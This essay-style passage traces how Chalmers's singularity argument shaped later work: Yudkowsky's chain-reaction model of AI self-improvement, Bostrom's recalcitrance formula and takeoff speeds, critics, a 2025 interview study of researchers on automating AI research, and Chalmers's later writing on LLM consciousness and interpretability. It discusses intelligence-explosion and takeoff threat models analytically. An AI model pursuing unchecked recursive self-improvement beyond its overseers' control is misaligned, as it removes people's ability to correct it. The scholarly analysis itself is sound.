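The philosopher David Roden borrowed the term "extendible" for his chapter on posthumans, along with Chalmers's remark that better sex would not produce genius babies. But Roden said that improving an extendible technology must bring "corresponding increases" in intelligence, which builds something like proportionality into the definition. Chalmers kept extendibility and proportionality separate because he needed extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+.

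### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

The clearest case of a later writer taking up the content of Chalmers's argument is Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report about returns on investment. Yudkowsky quoted the proportionality thesis from Chalmers's reply to the symposium to explain the question he wanted to answer, which was how much further improvement an AI gets if it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again. He referred readers to Chalmers, and to Muehlhauser and Salamon, for replies to the view that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle.

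He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies away. If it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

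- **Fizzle (*k* below 1).** Each further improvement takes exponentially more work. For example, suppose that 1,000 units of work bring an improvement of log₁₀ 1,000, or 3 units. Adding those 3 units to the work raises the total improvement only to log₁₀ 1,003, or about 3.0013.
- **Combustion (*k* slightly above 1).** AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
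- **Explosion (*k* well above 1, with quick returns).** A system improves rapidly by rewriting its own software or by getting hold of much more hardware.

If we treat percentage gains in intelligence like neutrons in a chain reaction, *k* is each gain divided by the one before. In Chalmers's series of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, *k* is ½. The proportionality thesis implies that *k* is at least 1. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated a similar quantity, putting the gain from each point of AI capability at about 0.6 of another point.

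The comparison also accounts for time, which the proportionality thesis leaves out. The Chicago pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. About 0.6% of its neutrons were delayed, and without them *k* would have been 0.9946. Because the reaction depended on these delayed neutrons, it grew slowly enough for people to control. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve its software at once may progress far faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if both get equally large returns. Ord later made a related point in his work on generation times.

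Yudkowsky took from Chalmers a short, exact statement of the claim in dispute. He already knew that returns matter, since he had argued about them with Hanson well before Chalmers's article appeared. He cautioned that the uranium was only a simple example and proves nothing about AI.

### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thanked Chalmers for discussions that had helped him clarify his thinking. He thanked dozens of other people in the same list, including seven who had written for the symposium. He also mentioned Chalmers and Moravec as defenders of the evolutionary argument for human-level AI. But he handled the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in his own way, with a formula:

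rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power (O) is the effort, weighted by its quality, that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance (R) is how much of this effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. For example, if a unit of intelligence takes 20 units of effort and the project supplies 100 units a year, intelligence rises by five units a year.

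This formula is true by definition, so it cannot show that an explosion will happen. Bostrom's case depends on how the two quantities change. He expected optimization power to rise once AI reached the human level, because success would attract interest and money. It would rise faster after what he called the crossover, when the system's own work becomes the main cause of its further improvement.

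*Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to the chapter, uses Google to show how far away a crossover might be. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The staff save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only about 0.05% faster. Google's products would speed up its progress much more if they did most of its employees' work.

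Once a system does most of the work on itself, its optimization power might be proportional to its intelligence. Growth then depends on recalcitrance. With the same starting point as in the growth equation that Ord explains (intelligence at 1, growing by 10% a year), the results are:

| What happens to recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of change, dI/dt | Time to a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
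| It rises with the square of intelligence | 0.1 / I | about 50,000 years |
| It rises in proportion to intelligence | 0.1 | 990 years |
| It stays the same | 0.1 × I | 46 years |
| It falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | 0.1 × I² | 9.9 years |

Bostrom's model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months makes the assumption in the last row, with much faster growth at the start.

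Chalmers starts his induction with a machine more intelligent than its designers and asks what it can design. Bostrom adds up the effort from every source, so he can also describe the years in which people improve an AI that is still weaker than they are. His formula also includes time, whereas Chalmers counts generations and needs a separate premise about how long each one takes.

Later writers still need similar assumptions. The online guide lists ten steps in Bostrom's argument, one of which is that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. This step plays the same role as Chalmers's proportionality thesis, since both arguments fail if recalcitrance grows enough.

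Bostrom also reached a bolder conclusion about how quickly human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. He thought the change would probably take minutes to days (a fast takeoff) or months to years (a moderate one), though he did not rule out decades or centuries (a slow one). Chalmers's last two premises allow decades for each step, so they could be true even if the takeoff is slow, and evidence against a fast takeoff doesn't necessarily count against them.

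Bostrom's formula also has the disadvantage of requiring a scale for intelligence, since recalcitrance that is constant on one scale can rise on another. Chalmers's version that does not rely on a notion of intelligence reduces this problem, but Bostrom's formula does not use it.

Bostrom expected low recalcitrance partly because a human-level AI could read the whole internet and quickly become much more capable. A participant in the reading group asked why such an AI would not have read most of it already, before reaching the human level. Developers did train language models on enormous amounts of online text while the models were still far below the human level in most respects, so that source of rapid improvement was largely used up early. The participant made the same point about buying more hardware, and developers also increased their hardware enormously along the way. Bostrom's general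 formula still stands, but these two reasons to expect a sudden jump now look weak.

### Standing among philosophers, and teaching

Even if Chalmers contributed little to Bostrom's formula, he may have made philosophers more willing to discuss the subject. Goertzel argued that Yudkowsky had already expressed nearly all the main ideas of *Superintelligence*, often more bluntly, and that Bostrom presented them with the detail and force of a first-rate analytic philosopher. Goertzel thought Chalmers had earlier done the same for the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil.

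Critics' attention is better evidence, because they had no reason to flatter Chalmers. When Thorstad argued against the singularity hypothesis in 2024, he treated Chalmers and Bostrom as two of its main philosophical defenders. According to *Summary*, he raised one set of objections to Chalmers's example of Turing and another to Bostrom's claims about recalcitrance. A philosopher who wanted to reject the hypothesis in 2024 still had to deal with Chalmers's argument for proportionality.

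But Chalmers's influence on philosophers is hard to separate from Bostrom's. *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press, reached far more people than a special issue of a journal. Goertzel thought the book had probably helped prompt the public warnings about AI from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Philosophers who took up the subject after 2014 may have done so because of Bostrom or the warnings, and only later read Chalmers.

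Bostrom also abandoned the word "singularity", which he thought had too many meanings and associations with technological utopia. Chalmers had tried to keep the word usable by defining it precisely. Later work on AI risk mostly followed Bostrom and used terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "takeoff".

Chalmers's article has also become teaching material. Schneider, who had criticized his views on uploading in the symposium, reprinted it in the second edition of her anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016). The anthology uses science fiction to introduce philosophical problems and includes readings on personal identity and free will. The online guide to Bostrom's chapter also recommends Chalmers's article for further reading on self-improvement.

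### How researchers discuss the question now

Much of the recent debate uses economics. One reader of *Summary* objected to Thorstad that the strongest arguments for an explosion no longer start from an analysis of intelligence. According to this reader, they now depend on whether AI makes research cheaper fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Ord and the defenders of *Rebooting the Singularity* also use models from growth economics. This approach resembles Chalmers's suggestion that a defender replace intelligence with something more specific, but the models come from economists' work on technological growth.

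Computer scientists often trace the idea through other people. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces it from Good to Yudkowsky's work on "seed AI" and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, and does not include Chalmers in that history. The paper also goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who began thinking in the late 1940s about machines that build other machines. He believed that below a certain level of complexity, a machine can build only simpler ones. Above that level, each machine could build a more complex one, and the process could become "explosive".

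Zhang and colleagues propose that an AI similarly needs access to a sufficiently complete description of how it works before it can keep improving itself. They find no evidence that current language models have such access. When language models revise their own answers without outside feedback, the gains usually stop after a few rounds, and the answers sometimes get worse.

This is a difficulty for a system that edits itself, but less so for Chalmers's argument, which requires only that each machine can create a better one. Human engineers have built steadily better AI without a complete description of their own brains, and an AI could likewise work on its successor by writing code, running experiments and measuring the results.

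Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the best source on who now debates the question. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The paper's account of the earlier theory begins with Good and continues with Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

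Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. The participants mostly discussed practical matters:

- **Computing power.** Eleven mentioned it as a possible limit on automated research. Some saw a problem that engineers could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion.
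- **Ideas.** Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.
- **Signs of progress.** Several wanted to track how long a task AI can complete by itself, or how much faster it makes human researchers.
- **Regulation.** They disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or companies if AI crossed them. Almost all favoured more transparency.

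Several of these topics correspond to parts of Chalmers's argument. Doubts about whether AI can have good research ideas are doubts about whether it has the capacity to design a better successor. An enforced red line would be a defeater. But the researchers treated these topics as engineering and policy problems, with evidence that did not exist in 2010. The definition Field and colleagues gave them also differs from Chalmers's premises. Under that definition, each generation of AI improves on the last "faster and better" than before, whereas Chalmers's argument can succeed with a steady percentage gain.

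The interviews also show that the subject has not become respectable everywhere. Researchers at the leading companies said their colleagues discussed it regularly and managers encouraged this. Academics were more sceptical, and one said people who raised it at a university risked looking like cranks. Chalmers had hoped to bring the idea from internet forums into universities. By 2025 the most active discussion was inside companies, although many philosophers were writing about it too.

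The sample is small and probably favours people who already took the question seriously. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed to take part, including ten they found through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues do not claim that the group represents AI researchers in general.

### Chalmers on language models

Chalmers has since written more about whether AI systems have minds than about whether they will design better AI. In "Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?" (2023), he estimated a less than 10% chance that the language models of the time were conscious. He thought many of them lacked features that leading theories connect with consciousness, such as senses, a body, unified goals and a process that feeds information back through the system.

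He expected developers to add many of these features. He suggested that it would be reasonable to give at least a 50% chance that sophisticated systems with all of them would exist within a decade, and at least a 50% chance that such systems would be conscious. Together, these figures give at least a 25% chance of conscious systems within a decade. He called the extended systems "LLM+", a name that recalls AI+, but an LLM+ is a language model with additional abilities and need not be more intelligent than every human.

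This work addresses a question that the 2010 article left open, whether a system that is not a close copy of a brain could be conscious. The article's replacement argument applies only to close copies, so Chalmers had to compare the features of language models with those that various theories of consciousness require. He still held that being made of silicon does not in itself prevent a system from being conscious.

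In 2024 Chalmers co-authored *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, which argues that AI companies should prepare for a realistic possibility that some systems will soon matter morally for their own sake. He raised a similar worry in 2010 about switching off simulated worlds full of conscious AI.

His 2025 paper on "propositional interpretability" is closer to his earlier concern with controlling machines. He proposed that researchers try to work out from an AI's internal processes what it believes, wants and intends, and record how these attitudes change. In 2010 he had warned that people who make AI by learning or evolution can shape its values only indirectly. A reliable method would let designers check what a machine had come to want before they allowed it to design a successor, though it would not give them direct control over its values.
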